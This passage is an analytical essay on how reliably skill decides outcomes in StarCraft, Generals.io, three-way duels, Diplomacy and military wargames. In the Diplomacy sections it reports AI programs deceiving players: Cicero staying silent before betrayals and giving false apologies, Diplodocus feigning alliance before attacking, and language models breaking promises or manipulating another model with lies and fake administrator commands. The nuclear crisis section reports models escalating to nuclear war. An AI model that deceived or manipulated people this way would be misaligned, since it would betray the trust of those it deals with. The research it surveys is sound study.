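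A surprise opening relies on the opponent not scouting it in time. Suppose a weaker player normally wins 30% of games but has one surprise that wins 50% of the time and works only once. Using it raises the player's chance of winning a single game by 20 percentage points, but raises the chance of winning a best-of-seven series only from 13% to 16%, because the player must still win at least three other games without it.

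Early rushes also tend to work less well as opponents learn to expect them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that programs training against each other at first favoured risky, very quick attacks and later abandoned them. Even a successful rush wins only one game in a series. In a 2019 semifinal, the South Korean professional Stats lost the first game to an early rush by Serral of Finland and the second after a long stalemate, then won three in a row to take the series (*Stats defeats Solar to win ASUS ROG Summer 2019*). If two players are equal, the one who is down 2–0 would come back to win such a series one time in eight.

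### From one map to a series

Professionals call each game a map and usually play a series of them. Blizzard, the game's publisher, rates players on its own scale, called MMR. Vinyals and colleagues give its formula for a single map:

chance that the stronger player wins ≈ Φ(rating lead / 568)

This is the noise model with a standard deviation of 568 points. Vinyals and colleagues checked it against real results for players rated above 6,000, roughly the level of strong grandmasters (StarCraft's top league), and found a close fit. If the maps are independent, it also gives the chance of winning a series:

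| Rating lead | One map | Best of five | Best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| 200 | 64% | 75% | 78% |
| 300 | 70% | 84% | 87% |
| 500 | 81% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A player who wins 70% of maps has an 87.4% chance of winning a best-of-seven series, which is the sum of the chances of each winning score. The chance of a 4–0 win is 0.7⁴, or 24.0%. In a 4–1 win, the loss can come in any of the first four maps, so the chance is 4 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 28.8%. Similarly, the chance of a 4–2 win is 10 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3², or 21.6%, and the chance of a 4–3 win is 20 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 13.0%.

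A point on this scale is worth only about half an Elo point, but the ratings cover a wide range. About 84% of ranked players are below 3,700, and a typical grandmaster might be at 6,000. If the formula held over such a large gap, the player at 3,700 would win about one map in 40,000. Across the whole population, skill therefore predicts StarCraft results very well, as it does in chess. Upsets are common among professionals mainly because their ratings are close together. Grovbolle (2013) warned in *Tasteless was right* that readers of the ratings site Aligulac, which has its own scale, should not read much into gaps of about 250 points or less.

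The best player can still dominate a field of professionals. Serral won 17 of 18 maps at a Montreal tournament in September 2019, about a month after losing to Stats. That was a record for the tournament's circuit, so it probably overstates even Serral's usual win rate. Eighteen maps are also too few to estimate that rate precisely, since a player with a true win rate of 76% would do this well about one time in twenty.

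### AlphaStar against professionals

AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program, learned StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against many versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, first TLO and then MaNa, 5–0 each. TLO usually played Zerg, one of the game's three "races", but played this match as Protoss. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

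The professionals faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so they couldn't learn one version's habits and exploit them in the next game. The size of AlphaStar's advantage is also very uncertain from the scores, because a player who wins 75% of maps has a 24% chance of winning five in a row.

People then disputed whether the matches had been fair. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, citing its average of about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either human opponent, and its reaction time of about 350 milliseconds. But an average doesn't show how fast AlphaStar acted in battle. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined the fastest five-second bursts in each game. MaNa's fastest burst in one game came from switching between groups of units early on and had little effect on play, whereas AlphaStar's bursts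 came during combat, and every action in them was precise.

Human professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, while AlphaStar peaked at close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises a critique that reported five-second bursts above 1,000 actions a minute. The figure depends on which actions count, but Korzekwa also concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

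AlphaStar's second advantage was that it could see everything within its units' sight at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera. That version had trained for only seven days, and MaNa found a serious flaw in how it handled its units, so the loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered. In a later test against the game's built-in opponent, versions of AlphaStar trained only to imitate humans won 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it.

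### The 2019 ladder results

DeepMind then tightened the limits. The new AlphaStar used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who advised the team and was a co-author of its paper, approved the conditions. The program played anonymously on Blizzard's European ladder, a ranking system that matches players of similar strength:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Wins in 30 games |
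|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

AlphaStar's ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players, but it could not beat the very best, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. TLO's rating was about 6,336, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best. Opponents didn't know whom they were playing, so they had little chance to search for weaknesses, though MaNa said a professional could still spot some.

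Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with different limits on their actions and rated them by their results against other AlphaStar programs:

| Action limit, compared with the normal one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on how fast the program could act made almost no difference, while removing it made the program worse. The researchers suggest that the faster versions spent their training perfecting how they controlled units in battle instead of learning varied strategies. The test used one map, a short training run and no human opponents, so it can't show how much bursts of speed help against a person.

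These results don't show exactly how much of AlphaStar's success came from execution and how much from decisions. Speed and a wider view of the map probably account for much of its 5–0 win over MaNa, since AlphaStar was no longer clearly better than professionals once DeepMind restricted both. The restricted version had also learned to play all three races on several maps, which may explain part of the drop. The restricted version's lead over ordinary grandmasters must have come mostly from its decisions, helped by its precision in giving orders, which the limits did not remove.

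### Newer StarCraft agents

Several teams built on AlphaStar's methods. *Adaptive Command* (2025) reports that two of the resulting programs, TStarBot-X and SCC, did well against master and grandmaster players, and that another, ROA-Star, had impressive results against professionals.

Much recent work instead tests whether general-purpose language models can play. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent called EpicStar, using OpenAI models up to GPT-4o, mainly against the game's built-in opponents at difficulty levels 5 and 6. *JEV-Star* combined GPT-6 with a fast controller that carries out GPT-6's plans. The combined system won all four of its completed matches against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two at level 7, the hardest level without cheating. The controller alone failed to win within 20 minutes.

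Those wins show a level of play far below AlphaStar's. DeepMind estimated in 2019 that the built-in "Elite" opponent was about as good as a human player in the gold league, the third lowest of seven. Four wins are also too few to rule out a true win rate of about 50%.

### Generals.io

Generals.io is a much simpler real-time game, played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. On every half-second turn, each player can move the units on one square to a neighbouring square. When armies meet, they cancel out one for one. The general produces a unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each square a player owns produces one too, so land gained early keeps adding units. Because both sides get only one move per turn, a program can't win by making more moves than a human, though the human still has just half a second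 to choose each one.

The 2026 Generals.io program by Straka and colleagues trained for seven days on four graphics processors, entirely by playing against itself. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public one-against-one ladder. Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a 199–70 record against the top two humans. By 20 September 2026 the record was 221–85, a win rate of 72%. At that rate the program would win about 90% of best-of-seven series.

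### Why strong humans still win a quarter of the games

Several features of Generals.io could help the weaker side. The game generates a new map each time, with mountains on a fifth of the squares and the two generals in random places at least 17 steps apart. One player may have more room to expand or easier access to castles, which produce extra units but take 40 to 50 units to capture. Neither player knows where the other's general is, and each sees only the squares next to their own. A player who sends an army through the unseen area may find a poorly defended general and win at once, or may lose the army for nothing. Both sides move at the same time, so close fights involve guessing.

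Skill reduces this uncertainty. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army, which gives clues about what the opponent is doing. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network appears to track the hidden general. After the two sides had met but before the program had seen the general, that part focused on the correct three-by-three block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess, and on the correct block or a neighbouring one 79% of the time.

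The results against all human opponents could suggest a ceiling on the win rate:

| Opponent's displayed rating | Games | Program's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 70% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 80% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88% |

The win rate rises slowly as opponents get weaker. But the displayed rating is a conservative estimate that starts low and rises as someone plays more games, so the bottom row may include strong players with new accounts.

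Other results suggest that any ceiling is well above 72%. The program won 48 of 49 games against three other bots and lost the other to a connection failure. If a bad starting position were often enough to lose a game, those bots would have won a few. Under the same fog and random starts, the very best humans won about 90% of their games against an earlier program, which Straka and Schmid (2025) describe in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*.

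Strong humans still win a quarter of the games, probably mainly because the new program is only moderately better than they are. It also has room to improve. By the time Straka described its development, it had fallen to second on the ladder, and some of the programs other people had built from the published code were arguably stronger.

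## Diplomacy and other contests with more than two sides

Most of the contests so far, apart from six-player poker, have had two sides, so one side's loss was the other's gain. With three or more sides, the weaker ones can all gain by attacking the strongest, a strategy political scientists call balancing.

A player who can't win may also decide who does, a role known as kingmaker. Suppose there are armies of 30, 40 and 50 soldiers, each army loses one soldier for every one it kills, and the army of 30 must attack first. It will be destroyed whichever army it attacks. If it attacks the army of 50, the 20 survivors then lose to the army of 40. If it attacks the army of 40, the 10 survivors then lose to the army of 50.

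Kingmaking, in which a player who cannot win decides who does, weakens the link between skill and results. Suppose the better of two leading players wins 90% of the games they decide between themselves, but a third player decides 40% of all games and favours each leader equally often. The better player then wins 74% of all games (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5).

Adding opponents lowers the favourite's win rate even when they don't team up. Suppose each player's chance of winning is proportional to a fixed strength. A player ten times as strong as each opponent, which is a lead of 400 Elo points, wins 91% of games against one of them but only 62.5% (10/16) against six. So a low win rate in a seven-player game doesn't prove that the others teamed up against the favourite.

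### The three-way duel

Game theorists call a duel between three people a truel. A puzzle in Futility Closet (2010) has three shooters named Weak, Middle and Best. Weak hits with probability 1/3, Middle hits with probability 2/3, and Best never misses. They take turns in that order until only one is left, and everyone knows how accurate the others are. The answer is that Weak should fire the first shot into the air.

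If Middle killed Weak, Best would kill Middle on the next shot, so Middle has to aim at Best. Best would rather face a return shot from Weak than from Middle, so Best aims at Middle, and nobody aims at Weak while all three are alive.

Let w be Weak's chance in a duel with Middle if Weak fires first. Weak either hits at once or both miss and the duel starts again:

w = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3)w, so w = 3/7

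After Weak's deliberate miss, Middle hits Best two times in three, and Weak then has the first shot at Middle. Otherwise Best kills Middle, and Weak gets one shot at Best before Best kills Weak. The chances of winning are:

- Weak: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, about 40%
- Middle: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, about 38%
- Best: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, about 22%

Shooting to kill would lower Weak's chance of winning. If Weak hit Best, Middle would shoot first in the remaining duel and win it 6/7 of the time, so aiming at Best cuts Weak's overall chance to 59/189, about 31%. Aiming at Middle cuts it to 50/189, about 26%, because a hit leaves Weak facing Best's next shot.

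In a two-person duel, with a coin toss for the first shot, Best would beat Middle 67% of the time and Weak 83% of the time. When all three compete, Best becomes the least likely to win.

### What the paradox depends on

The result depends on the firing order, on what the shooters know and on whether they can make agreements. The same three shooters have very different chances under other rules:

| Firing order | Choice of target | Weak | Middle | Best |
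|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, Middle, Best | Weak misses on purpose, the others aim at each other | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Weak, Middle, Best | Everyone aims at random | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Best fires first | Best kills Middle, then Weak gets one shot | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Random before every shot | Everyone aims at the stronger opponent | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Random before every shot | Everyone aims at random | 17% | 33% | 50% |

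With a random firing order, Best is the favourite again, though balancing still cuts Best's chance from 50% to 38%. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give the general formulas for this version. If the accuracies are a > b > c, the chances of winning are:

- Best: a² / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]
- Middle: b / (a + b + c)
- Weak: c(2a + c) / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]

The weakest player can still be the favourite in this version if the gaps in skill are small enough. Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, shows that the weakest must be more than about 41% as accurate as the best, and must also pass a second threshold that depends on the middle player. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which meet both conditions, the best player has a 30% chance of winning, the middle player 33% and the weakest 37%.

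These paradoxical cases don't dominate a whole league. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* models a league of players with every level of accuracy from 0 to 1. The most accurate players won most often when the firing order was random. When the weakest player in each truel fired first, players with an accuracy of about 0.55 did best.

Balancing also requires knowing who is strongest. If nobody knows and everyone aims at random, Best wins half the time under either firing order. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, found that even if only the weakest player aims at random, that player is the favourite in far fewer combinations of skill. A strong side can therefore avoid much of the danger of being targeted by hiding its strength.

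Agreements can change the result in either direction. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, studied three duelists who never miss. When all three fire simultaneously, holding fire can be stable if they can make an enforceable agreement, but without enforcement somebody always shoots.

The two strongest players can also cooperate without a formal agreement. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* (Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev, 2024) models a game in which players can base their choices on earlier turns and nobody gets a prize if all three hold fire in a row. In one equilibrium, the two stronger players tend to hold their fire, which forces the weakest to shoot at one of them, and the strongest is the most likely to survive. This equilibrium requires both stronger players to act before the weakest. The usual equilibrium, in which the two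 stronger players shoot at each other, also exists.

In most truels, skill only helps a player shoot, but in many real contests it also helps with defence. Archetti allows for this by subtracting a fraction of the target's accuracy from the shooter's. If the players' accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the fraction is one quarter, the most accurate player's chance rises from 30% to 40% and the least accurate player's falls from 37% to 28%.

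### How Diplomacy works

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet, and a player wins by controlling 18. The game uses no dice. Players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, and an attack succeeds only if it has more units behind it than the defence has. A unit can support another player's attack, so small powers can combine against a large one, and a player who wants to grow quickly needs allies. Promises aren't binding, and because orders are simultaneous, a player discovers an ally's betrayal only after it has happened.

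### Cicero and Diplodocus

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero became the first to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. According to Meta, it played 40 games against 82 anonymous people in an online league, sending an average of 130 messages a game. It scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. If the seven players in each game share a fixed number of points, a player who scores twice the opponents' average gets a quarter of the total, while an equal share would be one seventh.

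*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports observations by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Cicero generally told the truth about its plans, because players stop trusting someone who lies often. It generated several messages that matched its plan, and a filter rejected any that would hurt its position. If Cicero was about to betray an ally, the filter rejected them all, so the ally heard nothing. After a move that annoyed an ally, Cicero often apologised for not having seen their message in time. The ally often forgave Cicero, unless it had used that excuse before.

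Another Meta program, Diplodocus, played a version in which players can't talk. In one game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. The program moved into one of Austria's home centres, which usually means war, but then repeatedly supported Austrian units that didn't need help. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack.

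Diplodocus also took risks that experienced players avoid. As Germany, it built fleets early and left its border with France weak. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. Zijlstra thought copying this opening might improve an expert's average result, but disliked the risk of ruining a good game.

*DipLLM* (2025) describes a later program, a language model trained for the version of Diplomacy in which players don't talk. It won 22.3% of games when it controlled one power and copies of a rival program controlled the other six, whereas an equal share of wins would be at most 14.3%. It also took 23% of the points, which under the proportional rule corresponds to beating a single opponent about 64% of the time.

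### General-purpose language models

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested language models that had no special training for the game. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score adds the years France survived, the centres it held at the end and a bonus for an early win. Surviving until the game stopped in 1925 accounts for about 25 points. The table gives nine of the twelve results:

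| Model | Score | Uncertainty (±) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 | 1.0 |

The leading models are too close to rank, but they clearly did better than the smallest ones. Nearly every model's relations with the other powers became much worse as it gained centres, as expected if those powers were balancing against it.

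However, six hostile opponents are unlikely to stop a leader if most of them keep their units in place. The small models were passive by default. Mistral Small, for example, ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time under the original instructions. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small instructions that strongly encouraged attacks, it won 9 of 10 games as France, compared with 3 of 10 under the original instructions.

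The models were also unreliable allies. Over eight games each, four models broke an average of 35% to 51% of their promises. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another power's units. Some of this was probably incompetence, because the models often got support orders wrong and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

### When the strongest side gains from extra sides

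Balancing assumes that the strongest side is no better than the others at gaining allies. In the kingmaker example, a leader who won the third player's favour 95% of the time would win 92% of games, slightly more than the 90% without a third player. If a side's skill includes persuading others and choosing allies, extra sides give it more opportunities to use that skill.

Games between people provide some evidence for this. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in players' messages, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Eventual winners used more of them than losers with the same number of centres. The tactics predicted with about 61% accuracy whether a player would gain centres, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. The link is modest and may partly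 reflect reverse causation, since a player with willing allies has more to discuss.

Deception may be a stronger advantage between AI systems. Duffy and colleagues put a model in charge of Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and told it to improve relations. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Fake administrator commands worked in 31% of attempts and lies in 11%, though Mistral Small was the only model targeted. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the game Among Us, cites earlier findings that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. A side that is better at deceiving than at detecting deception could set its rivals against each other, but would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

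So far, though, strategy seems to matter more than talk. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy. In their own tests, o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even while it had a large army. Yet it outscored Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points when the models could talk, compared with 3.1 points when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. With only 20 games per model, the difference could also be due to chance.

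The strongest side also benefits if conquest adds to its strength. Amengual and Toral studied a truel in which a successful player converts an opponent instead of eliminating them. When the players' accuracies are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, this rule raises the strongest player's chance of winning from 29% to 39% and lowers the weakest player's from 36% to 23%. Diplomacy works similarly, since each captured centre supports another unit.

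### Coalitions that hold back effort

A coalition can be larger than its opponent and still lose if its members don't try hard enough. Kenkel and Ramsay (2025), in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, argue that a coalition's power depends on its members' effort as well as their capabilities. Members may leave the work to their partners or compete with them, so the coalition's power isn't just the sum of their capabilities.

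Suppose a strong side has 100 units, two allies have 60 each, and the chance of winning follows Tullock's formula with m at 2. If both allies commit everything, they have a 59% chance of winning. If each commits only 30 units, they have a 26% chance. Suppose also that victory is worth 100 to each ally and that committing the other 30 units costs an ally 25. An ally that does this alone raises the chance of winning to 45%, a gain worth about 18, which is less than the cost. Once one ally has committed fully, the other would gain only about 14 by doing the same. Each would be better off if both committed fully, but neither has a reason to do so without an agreement it can trust.

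Kenkel and Ramsay estimated their model using data on the escalation and outcomes of international disputes. They found that a country's population and economy mattered most for how effectively it turned resources into military power, with smaller effects from its type of government and from geopolitics. Allies can still help despite free riding. According to PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, their simulations suggest that earlier American involvement in major twentieth-century conflicts could have changed the outcomes, even though other allies would have done less.

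Having more than two sides in a contest protects the weaker ones when they can see who is strongest, can still defeat it together, and each expect to gain enough to do their share of the fighting. It protects them much less when the strongest side looks harmless, divides its rivals, or grows while they wait for one another to act. In the example, if the strong side grew by 10% a year and the allies didn't grow at all, its 100 units would exceed their combined 120 within two years.

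## Professional wargames

A military wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions for each side. Real battles are harder to predict than those in Diplomacy, where the side with more units behind it always wins, so umpires need some way to decide the outcome. They may judge it themselves, look it up in a table or calculate it with a computer model.

The Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, an influential early wargame, in 1824. Players wrote orders, and an umpire moved blocks on a map and told each side only what its troops could see. The umpire rolled dice to decide how much damage an attack did, since the same volley might hit many soldiers or few. In the 1870s some Prussian officers dropped most of the dice and tables and relied on an experienced umpire's judgement.

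Removing dice from a wargame can change who wins. Suppose a plan needs three attacks in a row to succeed, and each has a two-thirds chance. The plan works about 30% of the time with dice, but every time if an umpire always announces the most likely result of each attack. The designers of a wargame therefore partly choose how much luck it contains.

### From a force ratio to a result

A combat results table lists the outcome for each force ratio (the attacker's strength divided by the defender's) and die roll. The Dupuy Institute's *More Combat Results Tables from War by Numbers* describes one from the 1960s by Avalon Hill, a publisher of board wargames. In that table, an attacker wins a third of the time at 1-to-1 and always wins at 3-to-1.

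Suppose units with a total strength of 7 attack a unit with a strength of 3. The ratio is 2.33, which tables of this kind normally round down to 2-to-1. The Dupuy Institute's description implies these results for a six-sided die:

| Result at 2-to-1 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Attacker wins outright | 2 in 6 |
| Exchange: the defender loses everything and the attacker loses at least as much strength | 2 in 6 |
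| Defender wins | 2 in 6 |

The attacker usually has some force left after an exchange, and so wins about two-thirds of the time. But if the attacking force is a single unit of strength 7, it can't lose only part of its strength, so an exchange eliminates both sides.

Good players try to avoid depending on the die. Suppose an attacker with 12 points of strength faces two separate defenders with 4 each. If the attacker splits the force evenly, each attack is at 6 to 4, which rounds down to 1-to-1, and there is a 44% chance that both fail. Sending all 12 points against one defender gives 3-to-1 odds and a certain win. Much of the skill in such a game is in arranging attacks that can't fail, which is possible only because the designer made 3-to-1 a guaranteed victory.

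### Dice, players and assumptions

The result of a wargame can vary with the dice, the players' choices, or the designers' assumptions about the scenario, such as how well a weapon works. Some of these can affect the result much more than others.

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which they ran for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They normally assumed that 5.6% of subsonic anti-ship missiles would get through ships' defences, but in some games they raised this to 25%. The higher figure is closer to the historical record, in which 27% of missiles fired at alert, defended ships hit their targets (34 of 124).

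If one side fires 200 missiles and each has an independent 5.6% chance of hitting, it will score about 11 hits, with luck typically changing that by about 3. With a 25% chance, the expected number of hits is 50. Luck mostly averages out over 200 missiles, but an error in the assumed hit chance affects every one of them.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Cancian and colleagues played their game 24 times, using the same rules throughout but changing the assumptions. *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*, a 2022 report by Army Times, describes retired officers and other experts gathered around separate maps showing the American and Chinese views of the conflict. Most games covered about three weeks of fighting, after which the staff judged who was winning:

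| Assumptions | Games | Chinese victory | Stalemate | Chinese defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Taiwan and its allies | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Most likely (the base case) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Favourable to China | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out a separate set of even more pessimistic games, named Ragnarok. Cancian and colleagues give the number of games favourable to China as 18 or 19 in different places, but the outcomes they list add up to 15.

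Whether the United States fought at all made the clearest difference. When it did, the result depended heavily on how quickly it sank the ships carrying Chinese troops and supplies. Delayed American mobilisation gave China time to land far more soldiers, and a slow reaction by Taiwan's army helped them advance.

The base case also assumed that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile, could hit moving ships, though this is uncertain. The assumption was important because the United States had thousands of these missiles. When the team dropped only this assumption, three games produced one Chinese defeat and two stalemates that leaned against China. That is one fewer defeat than in the base case, and the players' choices could easily explain the difference. The results became clearly worse for the United States when the team combined this change with at least three others that favoured China.

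A skill gap has little effect on the outcome of a contest if the skill is rarely used. In one of the two games favourable to Taiwan, the team assumed better American pilots and fighter aircraft, but these advantages hardly mattered because there was little air-to-air combat. In the base case, about 90% of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

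The players' choices greatly affected how many aircraft each side lost. The United States lost between 168 and 372 aircraft in the three base games, and between 90 and 774 in the games favourable to China. The second range was wider mainly because some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan while others held them back. China lost between 48 and 826 aircraft in the games favourable to it, depending largely on whether the American team attacked Chinese air bases.

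The outcome varied much less than the losses. China lost at least 90% of its amphibious fleet in every base game, and even in the one stalemate its position was hopeless after three weeks. But three games are too few to establish a win rate. If China had a 30% chance of winning under those assumptions, it would still win none of three games about a third of the time.

Other wargames about the same war have apparently ended differently. The Washington Times (2023) reports that analysts and organisers have said China often wins the US military's secret games. Outsiders don't know the assumptions of those games, so they can't tell whether the difference comes from the scenario, the rules or the players.

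### A defence that always failed

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found much less variation in a series of games it ran in 2014 and 2015 about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. A wide range of military and civilian experts played on both sides. Shlapak and Johnson report in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* that Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital, or both, within 36 to 60 hours in every game.

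Russia had 22 battalions and NATO had 12, a ratio of less than 2-to-1. But seven of NATO's battalions were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units, and NATO had no tanks in the field. Russia also had ten separate artillery battalions, while NATO had none. Russian players could pin down NATO's infantry and drive past it, and NATO's aircraft didn't have enough time to stop them.

RAND's team used combat results tables and scored each unit by its weapons, adjusting for training and supply. The defenders failed repeatedly, which suggests that no plan the experts tried could make up for the difference in forces. RAND then tried giving NATO about seven brigades, including three with heavy armour, ready to fight from the start. Shlapak and Johnson concluded that this force could prevent a quick defeat but not hold the region indefinitely.

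However, every game assumed, among other things, roughly a week's warning and a Polish army that stayed behind to defend Poland. Different experts could test whether NATO had overlooked a better plan, but not whether those assumptions were right.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side, Blue, couldn't intercept them. Red attacked first with a mass of missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

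The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. By Van Riper's account, they then restricted Red's actions so that Blue would win, for example by ordering Red to leave its air defences exposed. He stopped commanding Red in protest. Military officials replied that the exercise also had to train thousands of troops and test new methods on a fixed schedule, which would have been impossible if it had ended in the first few days. The military later acknowledged in its report that the restrictions on Red had guaranteed a Blue victory.

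Restarting was a reasonable way to continue the training, but it meant Blue's later victory wasn't evidence that its methods worked. Red's success shows that the simulated fleet was vulnerable to an attack its commanders hadn't expected, but not how often the same attack would succeed, especially against a commander who had seen it before.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also had language models play crisis games. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21.

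Every turn, both models announced an intended action and secretly chose their real one, from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. The game revealed both choices at the same time. The model that had chosen the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Some scenarios could last 40 turns, while others had a deadline after 12 to 20.

Each nuclear-level action in the game also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew it was unintentional. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Twice, an accident escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

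These are the wins and losses against other models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 beat Gemini 5–1, and the other two pairings finished 3–3. Claude had the best record, with 8 wins in 12 games against the other two models, although it was the oldest of the three. A player with an even chance in every game would win at least 8 of 12 about 19% of the time, and Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions. The results also don't show whether a stronger model wins more reliably, because Payne had no separate measure of how good each model was at strategy.

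The effect of deadlines is more striking. Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had plenty of time but escalated sharply when time was about to run out. All six of its wins came in deadline games, which would happen only 3% of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

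The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and the winner came from behind in eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by almost four points on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would remain fairly restrained. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

The scoring also affects what counts as skill. Because the more aggressive action usually gained territory, a model could lose by being cautious even if its caution would have prevented a disaster in a real crisis. The models also can't simply stand in for people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models responded more aggressively than national security experts to a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

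### Checking the models against history

A wargame can be consistent and still be wrong about combat. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on past battles, compared the Avalon Hill table with 116 engagements in Europe in 1944. Real attacks succeeded 79% of the time when the attacker's advantage was between about 1.2-to-1 and 1.9-to-1, but the table gives attackers at those odds a one-in-three chance of success.

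The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based on Casualty Effectiveness in Italy 1943-1944* similarly objects to a US Army planning rule. A 1991 training text said that, historically, a defender has about an even chance of defeating an attacker three times as strong. The Dupuy Institute argues that its data contradict this, and that the rule has spread into later manuals and informal models.

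The comparison is imperfect because commanders usually attack when they expect to win, so real attacks may succeed more often than attacks that players order in a game. The historical ratios also don't account for differences in weapons and training, which RAND's unit scores were meant to capture. The Dupuy Institute's criticism applies most strongly to models that predict the winner from a simple force ratio.

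Even with an accurate model, organisers could measure how much skill matters only if the same teams replayed the same scenario many times and swapped sides. It would take about 200 games to distinguish a team that wins 60% of the time from an evenly matched one, and each of Cancian and colleagues' games took the players a full day. Organisers tend to use their few games to explore different situations instead. CSIS's *Lights Out?*, a later study of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, spread 26 games across a wide variety of scenarios.

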